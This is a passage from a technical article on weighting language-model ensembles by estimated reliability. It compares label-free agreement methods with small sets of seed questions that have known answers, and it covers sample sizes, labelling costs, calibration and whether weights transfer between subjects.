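| After round 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| When the numbers stop changing | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

By the end, X's answer beats the shared answer of Y and Z, which a majority vote would have chosen. X comes out ahead because it agrees with each of the others on seven questions, while they agree with each other on only six. With three models and yes/no questions, a short formula gives the same result. Double each agreement rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under the method's assumptions, each of these numbers equals (2π − 1) for one model times (2π − 1) for the other. So (2π − 1)² for X is 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8, and π is 0.95. (With only ten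 questions, one changed answer could overturn this.)

The answers to the same ten questions fit reliabilities of 0.05, 0.28 and 0.28 equally well. In that case the models are usually wrong, and the right answers are the reverse of those above. More yes/no questions would not show which set of reliabilities is correct, so the tester has to assume that the models mostly beat chance. With three or more fixed options, wrong answers can differ from one another. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that the pattern of answers then determines the reliabilities, if the method's assumptions hold and at least three models differ from chance.

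### From reliability to weight

Each model's vote then gets a weight of

w = log(πm/(1 − π)).

On a four-option question, m is 3, and reliabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give weights of 2.48, 0.69 and −0.29. A model that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight because its errors are spread over three options. One model at 0.8 outvotes three at 0.4 but not four. The weight is zero at 0.25, the rate for random guessing, and negative below that, so a model's vote then counts against the answer it gives.

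A tester with seed questions could put measured accuracies into the same formula and test directly whether the seeds are worth having.

### Nine small models, with and without known answers

Rozza and colleagues ran that test with nine models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used 1,560 questions, with 600 from ARC-Challenge (school science), 600 from HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), 240 from MMLU and 120 from GSM8K (mathematics problems). They split the full set in half ten separate times. The label-free version, which they call the jury, estimated reliabilities from the models' answers to one half. The comparison version used the correct answers to the same half, so it had 780 seed questions.

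They also varied how much of each model's output the vote used. A model that answers A five times out of eight and B the other three can contribute a single answer, its most common answer (A), or the full five-to-three split.

| Accuracy | Equal weights | Weights from known answers | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per model | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most common of eight answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
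| Full distribution of eight answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Rozza and colleagues attribute 8.4 points of the jury's improvement over a majority vote to keeping the distributions (63.0% to 71.4%) and 5.5 points to the weights (71.4% to 76.9%). In the middle row, extra sampling alone adds almost nothing at equal weights. The split depends on the order in which the two changes are made. Adding the weights first would gain 9.3 points, and then keeping the distributions would gain 4.6. Any ensemble can keep the distributions, so only the gain from weighting is evidence about how to estimate trust.

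The experiment shows no clear difference between the jury and weights from known answers, although the jury leads by 0.6 points when the lead is calculated question by question. If the fitted weights are held fixed and only the test questions vary, the 95% interval for that lead runs from +0.1 to +1.2, which excludes zero. But the weights depend on which questions landed in the fitting half. When Rozza and colleagues also redrew those questions and refitted both versions, the interval widened to between −0.6 and +2.0, which includes zero.

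The interval makes it unlikely that known answers give an advantage of much more than half a point on these questions. It doesn't prove that the two versions are equally good. To show that, the researchers would have to name a difference too small to matter and find that the whole interval lies within it, and here the interval extends beyond a margin of one point.

Known answers may have helped slightly more than the comparison suggests. When Rozza and colleagues measured accuracy from the full distributions instead of single answers, the supervised version's score rose to 76.6%. With one answer per model and the same formula in both versions, the supervised version scored 0.8 points higher, though that difference could be chance.

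The jury beat the best single model by about two points, and most of that lead came from the 120 mathematics problems, where it was 20 points ahead. The two were level on the 1,200 questions from ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. A tester who used known answers to find the best model for each source, and sent each source's questions to its best model, would have scored 76.3%.

The nine models' individual accuracy also ranged from 24% to 75%, so good weights could help a lot. Zheng and Zhang found that even weights from seed scores hardly helped on panels of similar frontier models, so a tie between the two versions on such a panel would be weak evidence that they work equally well.

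### Using the agreement between pairs

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose two related methods. Optimal Weight applies the formula above to each model's accuracy, and they prove that no other rule does better if errors are independent and evenly spread. They call accuracy first-order information. Second-order information is how often one model gives a particular answer, given another model's answer, and a tester can count this without an answer key.

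Inverse Surprising Popularity uses only these counts. For each possible answer, the tester calculates the number of votes expected if the other models had answered differently, and subtracts that from the actual number of votes. The tester then chooses the answer with the largest surplus.

Ai and colleagues give an example with four models and yes/no questions. Models 1 and 2 are always right, and models 3 and 4 flip coins. On one question, models 1 and 2 answer yes and models 3 and 4 answer no, so a majority vote is tied. Models 1 and 2 never disagree in the record, so if model 2 had answered no, model 1 would have had no chance of answering yes. Averaging this zero with the 0.5 from each coin-flipper gives model 1 an expected 0.33 votes for yes, and model 2 gets the same. Models 3 and 4 get 0.5 each. The expected total is therefore 1.67 votes for yes and 2.33 for no. Each answer got two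 votes, so yes got more than expected.

The counts can also be used to estimate the model accuracies that Optimal Weight requires. One version, OW-L, searches for the accuracies that would best reproduce the counts. The other, OW-I, treats the answers chosen by Inverse Surprising Popularity as correct and scores each model against them.

With one strong model from each of four families, the three label-free methods beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three datasets. They also beat the best single model on two of the three, but on MMLU the best model scored 91.0% and the best combination 90.4%.

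Rozza and colleagues tried the same methods on their 1,440 multiple-choice questions, with one answer per model. A majority vote scored 62.3%, Inverse Surprising Popularity 68.9%, OW-L 71.3%, OW-I 71.6% and the jury 72.4%. The differences between the last three could be due to chance. OW-L and OW-I ranked the nine models in almost the same order as the known answers did, but they overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 and 10 points respectively. Shared mistakes would produce such overestimates, because the methods count agreement on a wrong answer as evidence that the models are right.

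### When models agree and are wrong

When models share mistakes, inferring reliability from agreement can rank the worse models higher. Suppose model X is right 90% of the time, and Y and Z are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time. X makes its errors independently, so it agrees with each copy on 66% of yes/no questions, while the copies always agree with each other. One-coin Dawid-Skene fits these agreement rates exactly by assigning Y and Z a reliability of 1 and X a reliability of 0.66. Adding more questions makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct them. On 20 seed questions, X would get about 18 right and each copy about 14.

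Inverse Surprising Popularity has the same weakness. In the four-model example, the counts would be identical if models 1 and 2 were copies of another model that answers by coin flip, and the method would favor their answers just as strongly.

The independence assumption also fails for real models, even though they are rarely exact copies. In Rozza and colleagues' panel, models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, even when they came from different families. But adding a term for shared errors to the method lowered the jury's accuracy by about half a point. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) warn in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that ignoring such dependence can produce badly calibrated and even confidently wrong verdicts.

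How often models agree on a wrong answer varies widely. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families never all gave the same wrong answer on 530 mathematics problems, but did so on six of 198 graduate-level science questions. It sets two of those six aside and traces the other four to conventions or rules of thumb that the models shared. Unanimous errors were much more common on medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on more than half of the questions in three medical tests, and between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth test, written for specialists, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement is therefore least trustworthy on hard specialist questions, where an answer key is also hardest to get.

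Evidence from outside the panel helped somewhat. On the first three tests, models that were shown retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14% to 27% of their wrong unanimous answers and 3% to 6% of their right ones. When told to play devil's advocate without new evidence, they overturned none of 746 unanimous answers.

The jury is also overconfident. Its average confidence in its chosen answer was 0.991, but it was right only 76.9% of the time. This is partly because the method counts eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. When Rozza and colleagues counted them as one, the average confidence was still 0.917. Rozza and colleagues say that the output needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability, and the usual recalibration methods need known answers.

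Zheng and Zhang point out that, in the extreme case, adversarial experts can deliberately align with each other, so agreement need not indicate reliability. In their test, five of the eight experts were corrupted. On economics questions, a majority vote scored 71.6%, while weights based on seed scores in economics scored 88.9%. The corrupted experts can't always have chosen the same wrong option, or the majority vote would have failed every time. If they had coordinated that fully, an agreement-based estimate would have rated them as highly as the copies above, but their seed scores would have been very low. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) proposes an agreement-based method that resists adversaries better than the standard ones, but it too works poorly when none of the workers is reliable.

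### Adding a few seed questions

A few known answers can resolve ambiguities that agreement alone leaves. With one answer per model, Rozza and colleagues found that EM had two possible solutions on every split. The one it reached from their usual starting point scored about 72%. The other gave the strongest models negative weights and scored about 9%, yet it fitted the unlabelled answers better, so choosing by fit would have picked the wrong solution. Ten questions with known answers would almost always show which solution was better, since one would get about seven right and the other about one.

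In theory, a few trusted ratings can also be enough to identify good items when most raters are hostile. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a crowd that rates items as good or bad, in which an unknown share of the raters may be adversarial. A manager also rates a few items. They prove that the manager can recover almost all of the good items, in a set where at most a fraction ε are bad, by rating on the order of 1/(βε²) items, where β is the share of all items that are good. That number doesn't grow with the size of the crowd, though each rater has to rate more items when fewer raters are reliable.

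The simplest way to combine the two sources is to run EM with the seeds' answers fixed, so that the first step guesses only the others. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, did this with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. Their method fits the models' probabilities jointly, so it doesn't have to assume that the models' errors are independent. Across five yes/no tasks, such as predicting hospital admission and spotting toxic comments, its estimates of how well each model performed had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the 20 labels alone. It estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of calibration error were as good as those from 539 labels alone.

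The gain was smaller for classifiers built from language models, where the error fell by a factor of 2.3. It also shrank as the number of labels grew. In one comparison, the method was 5.6 times as accurate as labels alone with 20 labels, 3.0 times with 50 and 1.6 times with 100. Shanmugam and colleagues measured how well the method evaluates models, so they didn't show that weighting an ensemble by the method's estimates would improve its answers. They also drew the labelled and unlabelled examples from the same source.

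Mixing a few seeds into many unlabelled questions can't correct for badly wrong assumptions. In the example with two copies, adding 20 seeds to 1,000 unlabelled questions would leave one-coin Dawid-Skene rating the copies at about 0.99, because the unlabelled questions dominate the fit. A tester who kept the seeds separate would notice that a model rated at 0.99 had missed six of 20. Seeds are probably more useful as a check on the agreement-based estimate than as part of it when they are scarce and the models may share errors.

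Known answers can even do harm if they replace a sound assumption. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared fits to repeated language-model judgments, with and without the true answers to 10% of the items. The known answers didn't improve the ranking of the remaining items. In settings where the judgments were better than chance, the probability of ranking a true case above a false one fell from 81% to 75%. The fit with known answers dropped the assumption that the judgments beat chance, and when there were few known answers and the classes were hard to separate, it sometimes ranked the cases backwards. A tester could avoid this by keeping the assumption when adding known answers.

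With only two models, some known answers are necessary, because the rate at which the models agree can't determine how reliable each one is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values of a Dawid-Skene fit for two language models that classified code comments. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) cites earlier work that found known answers particularly useful when each item has few labels. It also cites the view that known answers are essential when annotators are unreliable or share a systematic bias.

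In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether passages in company accounts met international reporting rules. GPT-4.1 had a systematic bias towards answering "not complied", which breaks the one-coin assumption that errors are evenly spread. On the 8,837 passages where the models disagreed, a classifier trained on human answers scored 81.7% on weighted F1. A majority vote scored 67.1%, and all eleven label-free methods that the researchers tried did worse than the classifier. The classifier learned from about 7,000 human answers in each fit and also read the passages themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how much a few dozen questions with known answers would have helped.

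## How many seed questions are needed and what they cost

The number of seed questions needed depends on their purpose. Ten or twenty can expose a model that is often wrong but always reports high confidence, while telling two good models apart takes hundreds. Correcting one model's probabilities usually takes a number somewhere in between.

### Telling two good models apart

Suppose models A and B answer the same n seeds. On each seed, the difference between them is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the probability that only A is right and b the probability that only B is right. The average difference estimates a − b, the gap in accuracy, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of

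√[(a + b − (a − b)²)/n].

Suppose two models have accuracies of 90% and 85%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of questions. Then only the first model is right on 10% of questions (a = 0.10), and only the second is right on 5% (b = 0.05). The accuracy gap of 0.05 equals two standard errors when the number of seed questions is n = 4 × (0.15 − 0.0025)/0.05² = 236.

Two standard errors is a common threshold for treating a difference as real. With 236 seeds, the measured gap will still be below that threshold about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. The tester needs about 475 seeds for an 80% chance of reaching it.

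Far fewer seed questions are needed when both models answer the same ones. With separate questions, each model would need 348. The number needed falls further when the models tend to fail on the same questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on only 7% of questions, 108 seeds are enough for the same 5-point gap.

A user who only wants to pick the better model can accept more risk. With 50 seed questions, the weaker model scores higher about 13% of the time and the two tie about 10% of the time. A wrong pick lowers accuracy by 5 points.

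These figures assume independent seeds. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* examined three studies of human experts whose seeds shared sources, and estimated the effective number of seeds at between half and three quarters of the actual number. At that rate, a tester would need roughly 315 to 470 questions to match 236 independent ones.

### Catching a confidently wrong model

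The same reasoning works for any score. The standard error of the average difference between two models is the standard deviation of their per-question differences divided by √n, where n is the number of seed questions. A large difference therefore takes few questions to detect.

Suppose two models are right on the same 70% of yes/no questions, but one always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.70. No number of seed questions could separate them by accuracy, but their average log scores differ, at −1.39 and −0.61. The per-question difference has a standard deviation of 1.72, so the gap of 0.78 reaches two standard errors with 20 seed questions. An expert that always puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, like some of those Zheng and Zhang added to their panels, would stand out after two or three seed questions.

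Rare errors take many more seed questions to find. If a model makes a confident error on 2% of questions, a tester using 20 seeds has a 67% chance of seeing no confident errors, and a tester using 50 has a 36% chance. The tester needs about 150 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Five seeds per subject or fifty

Zheng and Zhang varied the number of seeds for their seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro, using both subject weights and global weights.

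| Seeds per subject | Accuracy with subject weights | Accuracy with global weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.85% | 86.52% |
| 50 | 87.42% | 86.78% |

Equal averaging, which needs no seeds, scored 83.81% in the main experiment. Using five seeds per subject raised the score by 2.0 points with subject weights and 2.7 points with global weights. Another 45 seeds per subject added 1.6 points with subject weights but only 0.3 with global weights. With weights based on accuracy instead of log scores, the ensemble stayed near 85.1% regardless of the number of seeds.

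Claude alone did slightly better than any of these ensembles, as in the main experiment, so a tester could have used the seed questions just to find the best model.

Subject weights overtake global weights because there is a tradeoff between relevance and noise. A subject's own seeds measure how well the model does in that subject, but there are few of them, so the estimate is noisy. Pooling the seeds reduces the noise, but most of them come from other subjects, where the model may be better or worse.

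Let σ² be the variance of a model's log score from question to question within a subject, and δ² the variance of its true average score from subject to subject. With n seeds in each of C subjects, the mean squared errors in estimating a subject's true score are

- σ²/n for the subject average, and
- σ²/(Cn) + δ²(1 − 1/C) for the global average.

The second part of the global error doesn't shrink with more seeds. The two errors are equal when n = σ²/δ². If σ is 1 and δ is 0.25, for example, the subject average becomes the better estimate above 16 seeds. Zheng and Zhang's results are compatible with a similar figure. Their two accuracy curves would cross at about 9 seeds per subject if each curve's gap to its final level shrank in proportion to 1/n, and at about 16 if accuracy rose with the logarithm of n.

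### Blending subject and global scores

The tester doesn't have to choose between the two scores. A blended score starts from the global average and moves part of the way toward the subject average:

blend = global + B × (subject − global), with B = n/(n + σ²/δ²).

Suppose a model's average log score is −0.40 over all seeds and −0.90 in economics, and σ²/δ² is 16. With five seeds per subject, B is 0.24 and the blended economics score is −0.52. With 50 seeds, B is 0.76 and the score is −0.78, because the poor result is much less likely to be bad luck. The table gives the typical error of each estimate for ten subjects, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.25.

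| Seeds per subject | Subject average | Global average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The blend is better than either average in every row, but only slightly better than the global average at five seeds or the subject average at 50. It helps most near the crossing point. It is also practical because the tester doesn't have to know in advance which side of that point they are on.

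The tester can estimate σ² from the spread of scores within subjects, and δ² from how much the subject averages vary beyond σ²/n. Ten subjects give only a rough estimate of δ² for one model, so it makes sense to estimate a single value for the whole panel.

Simulations support setting the amount of blending once for all subjects, rather than separately for each. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026) studies a predictor that handles many recurring tasks, which correspond to subjects here. Each task has its own correction curve and only a few labels (known answers). Using cross-validation to choose a method separately for each task typically gave about 2.5 times the error of the best fixed method, and up to 14.6 times. Choosing one method using the labels from all tasks typically gave 1.05 times the error of the best fixed method, and never more than 1.4 times.

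They also show how much pooling labels across tasks helps. With 300 tasks and 16 labels each, and ignoring constant factors, using only a task's own labels gives an excess Brier score of about 0.16. The pooled labels determine the curve's shared shape to within 0.0035, and shifting that curve up or down for each task adds at most another 0.06. They advise ignoring differences between tasks smaller than 1/√n, or about 14 percentage points with 50 labels per task.

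Zheng and Zhang tested only the two extremes, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a blend would add to their ensemble. The gain may be small at their default setting, where an error of 0.25 in a model's log score changes its weight relative to another model's by only about 28%.

### How many seeds analysts give human experts

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions for continuous quantities, regardless of the number of target questions. Hanea and Nane think that is too few. They recommend at least 15 when there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts meet for at least a day. They say this figure comes from experience, not from studies of how experts behave or tire.

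Ten seeds are few even for Cooke's own score. An expert needs at least 20 to get a perfect statistical accuracy of 1. With ten, the test statistic's distribution is also far from the chi-square distribution that analysts use to calculate the score. Hanea and Nane found a good match with 100 seeds but consider that number infeasible for people.

More seed questions don't always make the result more stable. In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Cooke's Classical Model*, De Nooy (2025) removed experts and seed questions from 49 studies and recalculated the combined scores. For some ways of combining the experts, studies with more seed questions had more stable scores, but for others there was no clear trend. Studies with more experts generally had more stable scores.

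The usual 10 to 20 seeds therefore reflect the patience of human experts and set no limit for language models.

### How many labels a correction needs

Correcting a model's probabilities can take fewer labels than ranking it against a model that performs about as well, because a simple correction has only one or two numbers to fit. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) advises collecting 50 to 200 labelled examples from a new domain and refitting the temperature. Roitman says this typically recovers 80% to 90% of the lost calibration. The guide's citation for the claim that 50 are enough leads to a paper with a different title and different authors, so direct tests are better evidence.

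The term "few-shot recalibration" originally referred to a method that uses unlabelled questions. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) trained a separate model to predict the right correction curve for a new domain from a few of its questions. For Google's PaLM 2 Large on MMLU, this lowered calibration error by 16% compared with temperature scaling. The user needs no labels for the new domain, but someone has to train the recalibrating model first.

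Khan and Misri (2026) tested small labelled sets in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. They ran Laya, a small model that chooses among listed options and gives each a probability, on 1,065 synthetic questions. They grouped the questions by type and number of options and fitted a separate correction for each group. Before correction, the average expected calibration error (ECE) across the groups was 0.143.

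Temperature scaling lowered the error to 0.089 with only ten labels per group, and to 0.078 with 320. To cut the error by at least 35%, Platt scaling needed 20 labels per group, histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed near it) 40, and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 labels and reached 0.046 with 320. A tester with ten labels per group should therefore use temperature scaling, which fits one number, while a tester with more than about 40 can use Platt scaling, which fits two.

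How the questions were grouped mattered more than the number of labels. Laya was overconfident on questions with many options and slightly underconfident on those with three to five, so using one temperature for all questions raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. The results depend on synthetic questions and on answers supplied by another language model. When Khan and Misri left out one set of questions at a time, the average error after correction was 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random splits.

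Other tests gave numbers in the same range, with exceptions:

- *Emotion labels.* *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) tried 25, 50 and 100 labels on several datasets. On one, about 50 did nearly as well as the full set. On another, emotions were so rare that small random samples often contained no positive example, and more labels were necessary. On a third, extra labels hardly helped, so a shortage of labels wasn't the main problem.
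- *Answer biases.* *RBCorr* (2026) corrected models' preferences for particular responses, using 20 to 1,000 questions. About 100 gave stable results, and larger sets added little.
- *Thresholds by language.* *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set a threshold for each language so that a reliability guarantee would hold 90% of the time. With 20 labels per language it held 90.4% of the time on average, but the rate varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 200 labels that fell to 2 points. The paper recommends 100 to 200.

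The language result shows that a method can work well on average with 20 labels and still fail many users, because each user has only one sample of labels.

Fifty labels are therefore a reasonable starting point for a one-number correction in one domain, but too few to check whether the correction worked. In Khan and Misri's simulations, a perfectly calibrated model could score an ECE of about 0.20 by chance on 25 questions, and 0.05 on 681. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) found that one comparison between two related models needed about 750 labels to show reliably which was better calibrated.

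### What the seeds cost

Labels are usually the main expense, because someone has to write or find each question, establish the answer and check it. Mistakes in the answer key are especially harmful under the log score, because the models most confident in the right answer lose the most. Suppose two models answer every yes/no seed question correctly, one stating 0.99 and the other 0.90. Their average log scores should be −0.01 and −0.11. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the scores become −0.24 and −0.22, so the better model ranks lower.

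Several cheap annotators can sometimes replace one careful expert. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) simulated two to four error-prone annotators per example, estimated their error rates and corrected for them. Platt scaling fitted on the corrected labels reduced calibration error on all four datasets, but temperature scaling increased it on one.

Labeling can take little work relative to the job it serves. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used a model to extract facts from 5,018,080 police reports of road crashes. A few thousand human judgments, about 3.4 hours of work per coder, were enough to recalibrate the variables that had enough positive examples. Recalibration also takes less work than training a new model. *MedJev* (2026) found that conventional models trained on hospital data needed about 100 to 1,000 labels to rank patients as well as an untrained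 decision model on several tasks, and did not match it at predicting deaths in hospital with any number of labels tested.

Testing seven models on ten subjects, with 50 seed questions per subject, requires 500 labelled questions and 3,500 model answers. The table assumes that each question costs $10 (ten minutes of expert time at $60 an hour) and each answer costs 2 cents (2,000 tokens at $10 per million). These are round numbers for illustration, and users can substitute their own.

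| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking questions | 500 questions | $5,000 |
| One answer per question from each model | 3,500 answers | $70 |
| Eight answers per question from each model | 28,000 answers | $560 |
| Adding an eighth model | 500 answers | $10 |

At these prices, the labels cost about 70 times as much as the answers. Labels are nearly free if the questions come from a public benchmark or from forecasts that have already resolved. Answers cost more if each one comes from an agent that searches the web. At $1 per answer, one run of the panel would cost $3,500 and eight runs $28,000.

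With the 500 seeds, an overall accuracy gap of 5 points has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect the gap. Within one subject the standard error is 5.4 points, so only gaps of more than about 10 points would stand out. The seeds therefore rank the models well overall but only roughly within each subject, which is another reason to blend the two rankings.

The tester also has to repeat some of this work when a model changes. The old questions still work if the new version hasn't seen their answers in training, so the tester only has to collect the new version's answers. Skipping this step can leave a model poorly calibrated. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) fitted a temperature to each of several models, trained the models further for five rounds and then compared the old temperature with a new one fitted on fresh labels. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model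 trained on its own output, the ECE was 0.090 with the old temperature and 0.089 with the new one. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reference data, it was 0.247 with the old and 0.059 with the new, and a temperature chosen without labels did just as well, at 0.057. A user can't tell just from knowing that a model was updated whether its old temperature still works, so a small check after each update is worthwhile.

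### Choosing which questions to label

When labels cost much more than model answers, the tester can collect the answers first and use them to decide which questions to label. If two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the question adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 85%, the models disagree on 15% to 20% of questions. The tester could run both models on 236 questions and label only the 35 to 47 on which they disagree, without losing any information about the gap.

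Using only questions on which the models disagree works for accuracy but not for calibration. These questions tend to be hard, and Michael and colleagues found that models that are overconfident on hard questions can be underconfident on easy ones. A correction fitted only to the disagreements would therefore push the probabilities too low on everything else. It would also miss the errors that all the models share.

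The tester can fix this by also labeling a random sample of the unanimous questions and giving each one more weight. If seven models agree on 300 of 500 questions, the tester can label the other 200 and a random 30 of the 300, counting each of those 30 ten times. That takes 230 labels instead of 500. Sampling error in the 30 raises or lowers every model's estimated accuracy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the accuracy ranking. It does add noise to log scores and calibration estimates, because the models may give the same answer with different confidence.

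Adaptive tests for people use a related idea, choosing each question to suit the ability that earlier answers suggest. In the simplest model of such tests, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the person's probability of answering correctly. A question with a 50% chance of success therefore provides about as much information as 2.8 questions with a 90% chance. A tester with records from older AI models could find questions of suitable difficulty for a new one, but would have to add easier questions before fitting a correction.

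For rare outcomes, the most useful step may be to make sure the sample contains some positive examples. On the emotion dataset with few positives, *Fear Is Not Always Fear* found that 25 labels nearly matched the full set when the sample was guaranteed to include both positives and negatives. The paper treats this as a diagnostic, since a tester can't guarantee positives without already knowing some labels. A tester could instead oversample the cases the models rate most likely to be positive and reweight them afterwards.

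Testing in batches also saves model calls. After 20 seeds, a tester can drop any model that is clearly behind and use the remaining calls on the close contenders. But the threshold has to be stricter than two standard errors, because each look at the results is another chance for a random difference to exceed it. At two standard errors, two equally good models would appear to differ about 14% of the time with five equally spaced looks, compared with about 5% with a single look.

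## Whether trust measured in one domain holds in another

A tester who has no seed questions in the target subject has to use seed questions from another subject. In 1988 Roger Cooke, Mendel and Thijs published a test of whether this works for people. They compared experienced and inexperienced experts on questions from the experts' field and on "almanac" questions about general facts anyone can look up. Almanac scores did not predict scores in the field. The two groups did about equally well on the almanac questions, but the experienced experts did much better on the questions from their field.

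An analyst who used almanac questions as seeds would have given both groups similar weights and wasted much of what the experienced experts knew. Users of the classical model therefore made it a strict rule to draw seed questions from the experts' own field.

One comparison suggests that language models might need to be tested separately in each subject, which would mean paying for new labelled questions each time. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) used two tests of how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In one test, models answered MMLU questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. In the other, they answered 524 different questions and chose each time whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Across the 20 models that took both tests, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.00. However, the tests also asked for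 confidence in different ways, so the change of questions may not explain the lack of correlation. With only 20 models, the comparison could also easily miss a true correlation of 0.4.

### What has to stay the same

Seed questions can give a user a ranking of the models, the gaps between their scores, and a correction for each model's probabilities.

Picking the best single model requires only that the ranking hold in the new domain, but setting weights also requires that the gaps between the models' scores hold. In the softmax formula of Zheng and Zhang, the ratio of two models' weights is exp(τ × the gap between their average log scores). The old weights are therefore still right if every model's score falls by the same amount in the new domain, but too even if the gaps widen.

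A correction to a model's stated probabilities depends only on that model. It carries over to a new domain if, at each stated probability, the model's answers are right as often as they were in the old one. This can happen even when the ranking of the models changes. For example, a model that knows less about the new subject and lowers its stated confidence to match will drop in the ranking but stay as well calibrated as before.

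Zheng and Zhang's results on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro show what can happen to the ranking and the gaps. The weights below are calculated from the published log losses, with MMLU first and MMLU-Pro second.

| | Log loss, MMLU | Log loss, MMLU-Pro | Weights, τ = 1 | Weights, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.330 | 0.605 | 0.36, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.304 | 0.778 | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.15 |
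| GPT-5.4 | 0.581 | 1.151 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.03, 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 comes last on both tests, but Claude and Gemini swap places. With τ = 1 the swap hardly matters, because the weights are close to equal anyway. With τ = 10, a user who carried the MMLU weights over to MMLU-Pro would give Gemini more than half of the influence when it should get about 15%. A user with borrowed seeds therefore has a reason to keep τ low. (These two tests cover similar subjects and differ mainly in difficulty and in the number of options, so a change of subject could have a different effect.)

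### Experts built to fail in one subject

Zheng and Zhang also tested ensembles in which reliability depends strongly on the subject. They combined three real models with five synthetic experts on MMLU-Pro. In one experiment, the synthetic experts were specialists, highly accurate in biology, business or economics and unreliable elsewhere. In the other, they were corrupted experts, generally reliable but confidently wrong in economics. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy.

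| | Equal averaging | Global weights | Subject weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, biology | 98.08% | 94.60% | 98.95% |
| Specialists, business | 97.94% | 88.43% | 100.00% |
| Specialists, economics | 93.48% | 90.22% | 96.44% |
| Specialists, all subjects | 92.62% | 89.39% | 94.17% |
| Corrupted experts, economics | 67.41% | 84.74% | 88.89% |
| Corrupted experts, all subjects | 92.20% | 94.59% | 97.36% |

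With the specialists, global weights did worse than equal averaging in every row. A specialist does badly on most seed questions, so it gets a low global weight and loses influence in the one subject it knows. Weights measured on the wrong mix of subjects can therefore be worse than equal weights. With the corrupted experts, global weights helped because the confident errors in economics lowered those experts' overall scores, and subject weights added another four points.

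These experiments show that the method works when models have sharp strengths and weaknesses, but not whether real models have them, because Zheng and Zhang chose where each expert would fail and made the failures stop exactly at subject boundaries. The corrupted experts were also so accurate elsewhere that the ensemble reached 97% overall, whereas the best combination of the three real models alone reached 88%.

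Subject weights had a much smaller advantage over global weights with real models than with synthetic experts. On the panel of seven, the advantage was a point or less, compared with 4 to 12 points in the subjects where the synthetic experts excelled or failed. On the panel of three, subject weights gained 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and lost 0.1 on MMLU.

Zheng and Zhang never set weights on one subject and tested them on another. Even their global weights included seed questions from the subject being tested. Their results therefore don't measure what a user loses by using seeds from a different subject, although Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that the weights may not generalise if the seeds don't resemble the target questions.

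### Whether real models have stable strengths

Cacioli's data, which bear more directly on real models, cover 33 models and 1,500 MMLU questions in six groups of subjects, such as natural science and the humanities. For each model and group, Cacioli calculated the chance that the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

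Cacioli then split the questions into random halves to see which results repeated. The models' overall scores were very consistent between halves (correlation 0.87), but each model's pattern of strong and weak subjects was not (typical correlation 0.16). Each group had 250 questions, but strong models make few mistakes, and the median number of errors per model and group was 20. With so few errors, a tester could easily see a speciality that would disappear with new questions.

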